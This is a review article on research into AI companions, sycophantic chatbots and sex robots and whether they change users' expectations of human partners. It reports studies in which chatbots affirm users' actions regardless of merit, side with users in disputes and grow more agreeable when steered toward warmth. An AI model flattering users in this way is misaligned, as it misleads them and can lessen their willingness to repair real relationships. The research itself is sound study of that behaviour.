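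One woman in the study had come to expect less of a human partner. Her chatbot companion was so close to her ideal that she thought she could now accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family, provided it did her no harm. Researchers would not detect this change with a questionnaire about whether users demand more of their partners, even though the chatbot may have affected her life more than anyone else's in the study.

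For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people with current AI partners, nearly all women, recruited through a Chinese social media platform. Ten also had human partners, so they could compare the two. One called the AI her soulmate and her husband "the daily necessity". Another said her relationship with her human partner improved once the AI had relieved some of her stress.

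The most troubling account came from a woman who described her relationship with her AI companion as that of master and servant. She said she had become more selfish and calculating, and got upset when friends disagreed with her. Her therapist first suggested chatting with an AI, but later advised her not to rely on it too much. She also used AI to simulate playing with her dog, and found that she spent less time with the real one and resented cleaning up after it. "Frankly, I want to abandon my dog," she said, and she credited her human partner with stopping her.

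This is the clearest case in these studies of an easy substitute making a living animal seem like too much trouble. But it is one person's account, and she might have turned to a simulated dog because she was already tired of her real one.

Six of the 30 participants, by contrast, had deleted the written instructions that controlled their companion's behavior because they wanted to treat it as an independent individual. One said that even giving it a prompt felt like bullying. Complete control evidently doesn't always make people want more control, which counts against the simple version of the entitlement argument. But an AI without instructions is still built to please, so these users stopped giving orders but still met little resistance.

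Pang and colleagues conclude that AI partners amplify whatever the user brings, so that people who are recovering get better and people who are avoiding others withdraw further. This fits the interviews, but it would fit almost any result, because anyone who improves can be described as already recovering, and the only evidence for that is their own account afterward. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure people at the start and predict who would benefit. Pang and colleagues also belong to the community they studied, which probably encouraged franker answers but may have made them more sympathetic to AI romance, as they acknowledge.

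Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. This larger collection of accounts is more favorable still. In many posts, users said their lives had improved overall. Few reported harm, although some admitted to emotional dependence. But these were the community's top-ranked posts, and members are asked to be supportive, so unhappy users are probably underrepresented. The study also found that many of the relationships began while people were using a chatbot for something else, not because they had set out to create an ideal partner.

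### Giving the virtual partner a body

Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026), in *If I Can See You*, asked what would change if an AI companion appeared to stand in the user's kitchen or bedroom. All 17 participants used AI companions, 12 as close friends and five as romantic partners. They photographed places in their daily lives for three weeks, and in most cases the researchers then used AI to add the companion to the pictures, as if seen through special glasses. No participant tried an embodied version of their companion.

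One man expected that after intimacy with an embodied companion, real relationships might feel "rather flawed compared to it". He said a human partner would want him to be gentle and consider her preferences, while the companion "just skips all these certain steps". Another thought real people would seem less predictable and harder to engage with. Both also expected benefits, such as more patience with people or a chance to practice conversation.

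A third participant thought that hearing only a voice keeps users aware that nobody is there, whereas seeing a companion could lead people to believe that they no longer needed human help. This is a plausible reason to expect robots to have stronger effects than chatbots. However, the participants were making predictions about a product they had never used, and the interviewers had asked them to rank a list of risks that included distorted social expectations. The list may have prompted some of their predictions, since people who are shown a risk can usually think of a way it might happen.

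The study is more informative about the bodies users would design if they could. Some wanted a companion that aged along with them, because it would feel like a shared life. Others wanted it to stay the same, and one man specified "probably young". A human partner can't offer that choice. Spending 20 years with a companion that stayed 25 would be an extreme test of whether people keep separate standards for machines and humans, but that test won't be possible for a long time.

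### How little is known about sex robots in use

None of these findings comes from people living with a sex robot. *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study* explains that few owners exist, so most people surveyed about sex robots have never used one. Their answers show what the public thinks of the idea. Even those opinions may depend on the wording, since researchers in one survey warned participants beforehand that some questions might be emotionally disturbing.

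Research on dolls is only somewhat further along. The review *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* found 29 publications on sex dolls, of which five were empirical studies of their use, based on what current or potential users said. The review also cites a 2016 online survey of 2,000 German adults in which 9% of men and 2% of women said they had ever used a sex doll. With about 1,000 men in the sample, that is roughly 90 male users. Researchers could therefore use general surveys to reach people who tried a doll and gave it up, instead of relying on forums for enthusiasts.

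To find out whether ownership changes people, researchers would have to question buyers before delivery, preferably more than once to show any existing trend, and again over the following year or two. Manufacturers could invite customers to join the study when they place an order. Some customers might agree to be assigned at random to receive their doll or robot either immediately or six months later, perhaps in return for a discount. Those still waiting would be the control group, as in the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo.

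By the standard formula, the study would need only about 145 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in sexual entitlement (d = 0.33). If scores before and after delivery correlate at about 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts that to about 75. Detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) would take about 390 per group, or 200 with the adjustment.

The study would need better measurements than the existing surveys, including an entitlement scale that works and evidence of behavior as well as opinion, such as whether single buyers still date and how patient the other buyers' partners find them. The researchers would have to keep following people who stop using the product, because those who found it disappointing or harmful are the most likely to drop out. They should also record before delivery whether each buyer wants a toy or a partner. Desbuleux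 and Fuss could ask this only of people who already owned a doll, so they couldn't tell whether those in the partner group were hostile before they got the doll.

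## Experiments on whether agreeable AI makes people seem harder work

The main studies of agreeable AI are randomized experiments, unlike the surveys of doll owners. Nearly all the experiments used text chatbots, not robots or dolls.

The experiments mostly concern sycophancy, in which an AI system actively affirms the user's views and reasoning whether or not they deserve it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. The forum had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

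### Three chatbots with different manners

Between January and April 2026, researchers at Stanford and Oxford ran five studies with 3,075 American adults to test whether this sort of agreement affects people's closest relationships. They preregistered the studies by recording their predictions and planned analyses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out whichever result looks best.

All the chatbots used the same model, GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had standing instructions to affirm the user. The neutral one had no instructions about taking sides, and a second step deleted any validating language from its replies because these models tend to flatter by default. The challenging one was given a hidden exchange in which a user appeared to ask it to point out contradictions and bad reasoning.

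In Study 1, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be when they discussed a personal problem. Those who imagined talking to someone close to them gave more weight to emotional support, recognition of their strengths and a sense of certainty than those who imagined talking to an AI. Both groups gave about equal weight to practical advice. In Study 2, 391 people discussed a real problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher on the three kinds of support that participants in Study 1 had wanted more from someone close to them, but no higher on practical advice.

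Study 3 tested most directly whether agreeable AI makes people seem harder work. The 592 participants named someone they would normally go to for advice, talked to one of the two chatbots about a problem, and then said what they expected from a conversation with that person about the same problem. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

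Both effects are small, and they are based on people's predictions about a conversation they had not yet had. Some of the expected effort may also be realistic, because a person who has just explained a problem at length has to explain it again to a friend. This applied to the neutral group too, however.

In Study 4, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to use one of the three chatbots or no AI for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week with it about personal matters, such as a relationship or a career decision. The sycophantic group came closer than the neutral group to being as inclined to take a problem to the AI as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.33).

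The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.26). Both groups were fairly content, and the 0.19-point difference is equivalent to 19 in every 100 people answering one point lower. The two groups reported spending about the same amount of time with other people.

### Being nearly as good as a friend

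The researchers also asked participants how well other people and the AI understood them. On average, the neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than the AI, while the sycophantic group rated them only 0.13 points higher.

In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate change, the narrower lead accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, or 0.08 of the 0.19 points. Users' ratings of how well the AI understood them did not account for the difference when considered on their own. The researchers concluded that satisfaction fell because the AI's ratings came closer to those of the people in the user's life.

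In the comparison-level model, this would mean that people judge a chatbot and a friend by the same standard when the chatbot is good enough at what friends do. Participants in the sycophantic group did not feel significantly less understood by other people than participants in the neutral group did, which also fits this explanation, since they may have been getting much the same from their friends and liking it less. But the estimate leaned toward feeling less understood (d = −0.18), and a real difference of that size would weaken the argument.

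The mediation result has a problem, because part of the gap is the participant's rating of other people. Someone who has had a bad week with their family will probably rate them as less understanding and also report less satisfying interactions, whatever the chatbot did. That alone would link a narrow gap to low satisfaction. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but couldn't assign the gap, so the experiment supports the difference in satisfaction better than the explanation for it.

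A more mundane explanation is that the interactions really were worse. When the researchers analyzed the chatbots' advice, they found that the sycophantic one's was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Its users were also more inclined to act on its advice. A man who follows such advice may have a worse evening with his wife even if his standards haven't risen.

In a separate preregistered study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or see that person's point of view less, than discussing it with the neutral chatbot did. This is evidence against one version of the explanation, that talking to the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict makes people think worse of the other person. Twelve conversations might have a different effect.

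Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, although the researchers had listed it in advance, and it was entirely self-reported. Of the four main outcomes in Study 4, only the preference for AI advice differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above average did not. The last result is a little surprising, because *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who had talked to agreeable models rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and better than average.

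### The comparison with no AI at all

The three-week study's satisfaction result compares two groups who both used AI. *Techno Sapiens*, a newsletter about psychology and technology, summarized the study in *New study* and mistakenly reported that people in "the AI condition" ended up less satisfied with their human interactions.

The group without AI can't settle the matter because it answered only the first and last surveys, and the researchers asked about social satisfaction in the weekly ones. People who used any of the chatbots had slightly better emotional well-being than people who used none, though the evidence was only suggestive. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot did no better or worse than those who used the others.

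So it is unknown how satisfied people would have been without a chatbot. If their average would have been 5.70, the sycophantic chatbot made things worse and the neutral one made no difference. If it would have been 5.51, the neutral chatbot improved people's social lives, perhaps through better advice, and the sycophantic one did no harm. If it would have been 5.60, the sycophantic chatbot did some harm and the neutral one did some good. The answer matters a lot to someone deciding whether to buy an AI companion, but its maker has equally good reason to prefer the neutral design in all three cases.

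Few people also use a chatbot like the neutral one, which the researchers had to create by removing the ordinary model's flattery. The experiment therefore compares an AI with extra agreement to one without its usual agreement. Switching from an ordinary chatbot to a franker one could well have a smaller effect.

### Three weeks of Replika or Wordle

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared using a chatbot with not using one. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle on the *New York Times* website. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. The analysis covered the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

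On average, the chatbot did not significantly affect loneliness or scores on an 18-item social health questionnaire, which included satisfaction with friendships and with "the things you do with other people". Participants rated how helpful or harmful their daily task had been for their relationships, and those ratings did not differ significantly either.

The Replika group did, however, express a stronger desire for company after one week and again after two (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people. If they are right, it counts against the worry that an easy companion dulls the discomfort that makes people look for company. But on the questionnaire, participants only reported whether they wanted or needed company, support or someone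 to talk to at that moment, not whether a chatbot would meet that need.

Users may differ in ways the average doesn't show. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika, such as feelings or consciousness, reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). Most of the effects they reported were good. By the last week, the correlation between seeing Replika as humanlike and calling it helpful to one's social life was 0.71.

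This is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks. People who enjoy a chatbot are likely to find it more human and more helpful, and the researchers did not assign people to see it as more or less human. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika also did not score significantly differently on the social-health questionnaire, so those who thought it had helped did not measurably have better social lives. Even word-game players tended to say the game had affected their relationships more if they attributed a mind to it (0.33). Some people probably just give higher answers to this kind of question.

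Replika was not especially hard to give up, either. In a survey four weeks after the study, 22% of respondents from the chatbot group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of respondents from the word games group who had kept playing. An easy companion that most people stop using after three weeks is unlikely to change their standards for other people much.

### Whether the two results conflict

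The American experiment with Replika found no effect on average and the Stanford and Oxford experiment found a small harm, but the results hardly contradict each other.

Sample size explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. With groups of 78 and 77 people, the Replika trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.45, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference in satisfaction that the larger study found. The Replika result is evidence against a big effect on people's social lives within three weeks, and the larger study did not find a big effect either.

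The studies also made different comparisons. Guingrich and Graziano tested the effect of taking up a companion chatbot instead of a puzzle, while the Stanford and Oxford researchers tested the effect of making a chatbot people already use more agreeable. An agreeable chatbot could easily be no worse than Wordle and still worse than a neutral chatbot, especially if neutral advice helps people. The larger study also had narrower questions about satisfaction, which covered recent interactions each week. The social-health questionnaire also covered people's creative expression, their spare time and how well they coped when things went wrong, which a chatbot might not affect.

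| Experiment | Chatbot | Compared with | People | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Oxford, three weeks | Sycophantic GPT-4o | Neutral GPT-4o | 1,364 in four groups | Slightly lower satisfaction with others, same time spent with them |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Replika | Word games | 155 in two groups | No significant average change in social health or loneliness |
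| Cheng and colleagues, one conversation | Sycophantic model | Disapproving model | 800 in two groups | More sure of being right, less willing to make amends |

### Taking the user's side in an argument

Cheng and colleagues' experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026, are about what people do after a quarrel. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled an actual conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version that endorsed what they had done, and others to a version that disapproved of it. Afterward, the first group rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, take the first step or change their own behavior.

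Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects there were roughly twice as large, perhaps because people change their minds more easily about a dispute they weren't part of. When participants wrote letters to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. These unsent letters are the closest thing in the experiments to observed behavior.

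The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect. If the effect carries over to daily life, a user who is certain of being right would wait for an apology while the friend waited too, and the quarrel would last longer. The friend would then seem harder work for a reason that has little to do with the user's standards.

But the experiments had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. So we can't tell whether agreement made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more contrite. The later finding that a sycophantic chatbot didn't increase blame, compared with a neutral one, gives some support to the second possibility, though blaming someone is different from refusing to apologize to them.

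For companion robots, it may not matter much which it was. People worry that easy company lacks friction, and these experiments suggest that one kind of friction, being told they were wrong, makes people more willing to mend a quarrel. Someone who discusses the quarrel with a companion that never objects won't hear that, even if the companion doesn't flatter them.

### Why people choose the agreeable one

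In Study 5 of the Stanford and Oxford research, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, labeled only A, B and C, and chose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was objective.

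Participants chose after only three exchanges with each chatbot, and first impressions probably favor flattery. Nearly half still chose something else, so there is a market for franker machines. But the majority chose the agreeable chatbot after trying the alternatives, which suggests that many users would stay with an agreeable machine even if it offered a "frank" setting.

Cheng and colleagues found much the same preference with a different method. Participants who had talked to only one chatbot trusted it more if it was sycophantic, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". But participants in Study 5 who wanted objectivity picked the challenging chatbot, so people may recognize flattery more easily when they can compare chatbots, which someone with only one robot at home can't do.

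The psychologist Anat Perry, who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that such flattery "makes us feel good". That alone gives makers a commercial reason to keep it. A maker who measures success by how much people like the product, or how often they come back to it, will tend to make it more agreeable even if nobody decides to.

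### A robot that doesn't speak

The effects on apologies came from what the chatbots said about a particular quarrel. Robot pets such as Paro and Aibo can't tell an owner that the other person was being unreasonable, so there is little reason to expect the same effects from them.

The effect on satisfaction could carry over to robots in a weaker form. People sometimes feel that a dog understands them, and they might feel the same about Familiar, the bear-like prototype. But if the effect depends on coming close to what friends and family provide, a silent robot falls far short. It might come closer to a living pet. An owner whose robot always responded to her mood could start to find her cat cold, although the students in Alabama who spent a month with Aibo showed no sign of liking dogs less.

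### A robot that does

A talking robot can say anything that a chatbot can. The maker of Hyodol, a plush Korean doll representing a seven-year-old, wants it to love its users unconditionally, so it seems unlikely to be frank with them. If the doll agrees with its owner about a quarrel, there is no obvious reason why its words should have less effect than the same words from a chatbot.

Two results suggest that what a chatbot says matters more than how it is presented. Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machinelike, and whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written them. Neither made a significant difference to how much the replies changed people's judgment of a dispute, although people trusted the supposed human more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues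 (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks. The format had no significant effect on loneliness or on contact with other people. Neither experiment involved a physical robot, and the second did not vary how agreeable the chatbot was.

A robot might still have a stronger effect for other reasons. Users in the three-week study felt increasingly understood even though the chatbots kept no memory between conversations. A robot that remembers its owner's life could seem even more understanding, and some chatbots become more agreeable when they have a stored profile of the user.

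A body also encourages people to see a mind in the machine, and Guingrich and Graziano think this perception is what influences human relationships. They cite an experiment by Kim and McGill, one of the few to feature a robot, though only on video. People who watched a robot dance were afterward more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched a robot move objects. This is the opposite of the benefits that Replika's more imaginative users reported. Seeing a machine as human might improve a user's opinion of the machine and lower their opinion of people, but the evidence for this is limited to one video experiment and one set of self-reports.

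It is also uncertain how well results from one chatbot apply to another. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on the test that mainly measured agreement with factual claims, and the least on the one that measured behaviors such as softening criticism or accepting the user's account of a dispute. So a robot could correct its owner about the date and still agree with everything she says about her family.

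The biggest difference is between the participants and the robots' owners. The participants were mostly American adults who signed up for online studies, and in two of the experiments their average age was in the thirties. Many owners of talking care robots are over 75 and live alone. If an owner has no confidant, a robot can't make her confidant seem harder work. Much of what a robot like ElliQ says is also about exercise and medication, which leaves less room for taking sides. The results apply most clearly to owners who still have someone to fall out with. For example, if a widow tells her doll about an argument with her daughter and the doll agrees that the daughter was unkind, the widow may wait longer before calling her.

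## Time with people, attachment and dependence

In the three-week Stanford and Oxford experiment, participants seem to have found their friends harder work but still seen them as often as before. Time with other people barely differed between the groups (d = −0.03), so *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) attributes the drop in satisfaction to a change in perception, not behavior. Longer studies and studies of heavier users are less reassuring, but they are weaker evidence of cause, and almost all of them concern chatbots without a body.

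### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play after the games have stopped being fun. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether friendly AI could separate wanting from liking in the same way.

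They needed a chatbot whose friendliness they could adjust in small steps. Before a language model produces each word, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, which pass through dozens of layers of calculation. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add at one of these layers to push the model's behavior in a chosen direction:

steered activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

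Kirk and colleagues started with about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly reply with a distant one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets how much of the vector is added or subtracted. At +1 the chatbot is at its most "relationship-seeking", meaning it jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own and acts as if it cares about the relationship. At −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 the model (Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta) behaves as usual. Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but users can persuade the chatbot to abandon those instructions. In simulated attempts to do so, strongly steered versions hardly changed.

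The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of five doses and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half discussed government policy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

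| Rating (0–100) | Difference over the month | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Stable |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
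| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end | Not measured in between |

Over the weeks, people enjoyed the friendly versions less and the cold ones more, but they felt sadder about parting from the friendly ones. Appeal, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness level of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and found that the typical one released in 2025 was equivalent to about λ = 0.28, fairly close to the peak. Companies usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which would overstate how much users enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later.

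The trial gives stronger support to the claim about liking than to the claim about wanting. It measured wanting mainly by how much participants agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The average answer was below the midpoint of the scale, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People often feel sad at the end of a course or a holiday without depending on it.

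Kirk and colleagues ended their study with a behavioral test. They told participants that the chatbot's servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as among people in a separate study who had met the chatbot only once. But relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about it afterward.

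Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants showed signs of "dependency formation", meaning that their liking for the chatbot fell while their sadness at parting rose. The classification used only the direction of the two trends, so a slight fall in one and a slight rise in the other was enough, and "dependency" is a strong word for that. Relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, which implies rates of about 25% with those versions and 21% without them. Compared with political conversations with a cold chatbot, emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking one produced one extra case for every 11 people. Participants followed a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone who wanted the chatbot more would have used it more.

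The trial also cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement, because warmer settings made the chatbot more sycophantic. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers examined to 89% at the warmest, though the trial used a slightly narrower range. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but its memory made little difference to how much they liked it or how attached they were to it. This is some reason to doubt that a robot's memory of its owner's life would make the owner much more attached to it.

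### Relief from loneliness

People often feel less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as interacting with a person did. An earlier version of the paper proposed that feeling heard would explain the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill, because a perceived lack of support is one of the main sources of loneliness. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger, called the research the first rigorous causal evidence that AI companions provide "momentary relief from loneliness".

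A chatbot's momentary relief from loneliness may not last. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment with 296 first-semester students, a group in which many are looking for friends. For two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterward. The chatbot did no better than the journal.

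This is consistent with De Freitas and colleagues' findings, since an activity can cheer someone up every evening without making them less lonely in general. Kirk and colleagues saw the same pattern. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood more than relationship-avoiding ones immediately after a conversation, but the difference shrank over the month. At the end there was no significant difference in emotional health, or in a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10). That is good evidence that talking to a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for a few minutes a day has almost no effect on people's social lives within a month, but it can't show how either version compares with no chatbot.

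People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). The emotional group did about as well as people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations probably neither helped nor harmed them. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not assign people at random to the two studies.

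In their four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants a chatbot format (text or voice) and a kind of conversation. Neither made a significant difference to participants' social lives or their dependence on the chatbot. Participants could also choose to use the chatbot more than the study required, and those who did ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had.

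The second result is correlational, even though it comes from an experiment. A participant who had a bad month, or few plans for the evenings, might have used the chatbot more for that reason.

### A year with Character.AI

The best evidence that heavy users see less of other people comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Both surveys covered how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they did so for companionship and how much they confided in them. The second also covered how much time they spent with others in person.

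Heavier engagement was associated with less time in person on all three measures (standardized coefficients, β, of −0.14 to −0.17). A β of −0.17 means that someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would be expected to spend 0.17 standard deviations less time with people than average. The relationship is weak, and in-person time still varies widely among people who use the chatbot equally often. People who spent more time with others also had higher well-being (β of 0.14 to 0.15), after adjustment for their well-being a year earlier.

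Zhang and colleagues call this displacement. Their figures suggest that lower in-person interaction plays a smaller role in the link between chatbot use and lower well-being than they claim when they say it "mainly" explained the link. For intensity of use, the association through in-person time is about −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02, or roughly 30% of the total. The remaining direct association is −0.06, more than twice as large. It is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero.

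A bigger problem is that the study measured in-person time only once, in the same survey as current chatbot use, so it can't show that users' time with people fell. Suppose a user's closest friend moved away in the spring, and the user started chatting more with the chatbot to fill the evenings. A summer survey would record heavy chatbot use, little time with people and low well-being, although the chatbot caused none of it. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the chatbots, but not for earlier social contact.

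For many users, loneliness may lead to chatbot use, rather than chatbot use displacing time with people and making them lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students who used companion chatbots were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. Lonely people evidently seek these products out, whatever effect the products then have on them.

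The result is even harder to interpret because 63% of the original participants did not return. Most had stopped using the recruitment website. Those who returned had reported lower well-being and lighter chatbot use in the first survey, and were more likely to be single. If heavy users with busy social lives were especially likely to drop out, the link between heavy use and isolation would look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, which helps correct for differences recorded in the first survey but can't fully correct for others.

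If chatbot users were found to be spending less time with people in person, researchers would still need to compare that decline with the trend among people who don't use chatbots. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people that found daily spoken words fell by about 28% between 2005 and 2019. Chatbots good enough to keep anyone company arrived later, so something else was already reducing conversation.

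### Which comes first

Repeated surveys give a better idea of the order of events. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, so they could check whether chatbot use rose before or after loneliness did.

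When people started using chatbots more for company, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, according to a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, greater use did not predict a significant loss of connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn suspect that easy interactions with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people, according to PsyPost. That would fit the first result, though one might then expect the broader measure to fall as well. Dunn thinks a person's general sense of connection is slower to change. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions.

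HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study led by Aalto University in Finland. Researchers compared the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned Replika. The users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of a comparison group of similar people. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks an always supportive companion raises "the perceived cost of human relationships", so people gradually stop reaching out.

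This is almost exactly the change in expectations that critics of easy companionship fear. But the researchers also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to a companion during grief, loneliness or the breakdown of a relationship. Those events would make someone's later posts sadder anyway, and matching people on their earlier posts can't remove the effect of a breakup that happened afterward. So although the interviews explain how a companion might make people withdraw, they also provide the best alternative explanation for the posts.

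Isolated users may not benefit most. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes earlier research from the laboratory that conducted the Character.AI study. Users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. In Tokyo, by contrast, loneliness fell more among BOCCO emo users who initially had less human contact. Human operators wrote that robot's replies, and neither finding comes from a randomized comparison, so it is hard to say which would apply to a robot that runs on a language model.

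Other long-term evidence is limited. Pi and Hunter (2026), in *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions*, found just 17 studies. None defined "longitudinal", and few tracked how people changed during the study rather than only comparing them before and after. According to Pi and Hunter, researchers have largely not explored whether companions support human relationships or gradually replace them, or what risks they pose to older adults.

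### Three weeks without a loss, a year with a link

The three-week experiment found no loss of time with other people, while the year-long Character.AI survey found that heavy users spent less time with others. The studies' different lengths are probably not the main reason their results differ.

| Study | Length | Who decided how much people used the chatbot | Contact or connection with people |
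|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Oxford | 3 weeks | Researchers | Same time with others |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Researchers | No significant difference in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Participants, above a minimum | Heavier users socialized less |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 months | Participants | Heavier users spent less time with people |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Participants | No significant later loss of social connection |

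The studies that link more time with a chatbot to worse outcomes all let people choose how much to use it. Fang and colleagues found such a link within four weeks, so it can appear in a short study. One would expect this link if people with less company use chatbots more.

This result would also be expected if heavy use displaces time with people, because the two experiments in which researchers set the amount of use kept it low. In the Stanford and Oxford study, participants had four conversations a week. Even if each lasted 15 minutes, that would be only an hour, which few people would need to take from time with friends. The groups using the sycophantic and neutral chatbots also had the same schedule, so if talking to a chatbot had taken half an hour a week from each participant's social life, comparing the groups would not have shown it.

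The two results are compatible. Making a chatbot more agreeable doesn't seem to reduce the time users spend with people if they use it only a little over a few weeks. Heavy users spend less time with others, very likely in part because lonely people turn to chatbots. It isn't yet known whether heavy use then makes their isolation worse, and an experiment that limits everyone to ten minutes a day can't test this.

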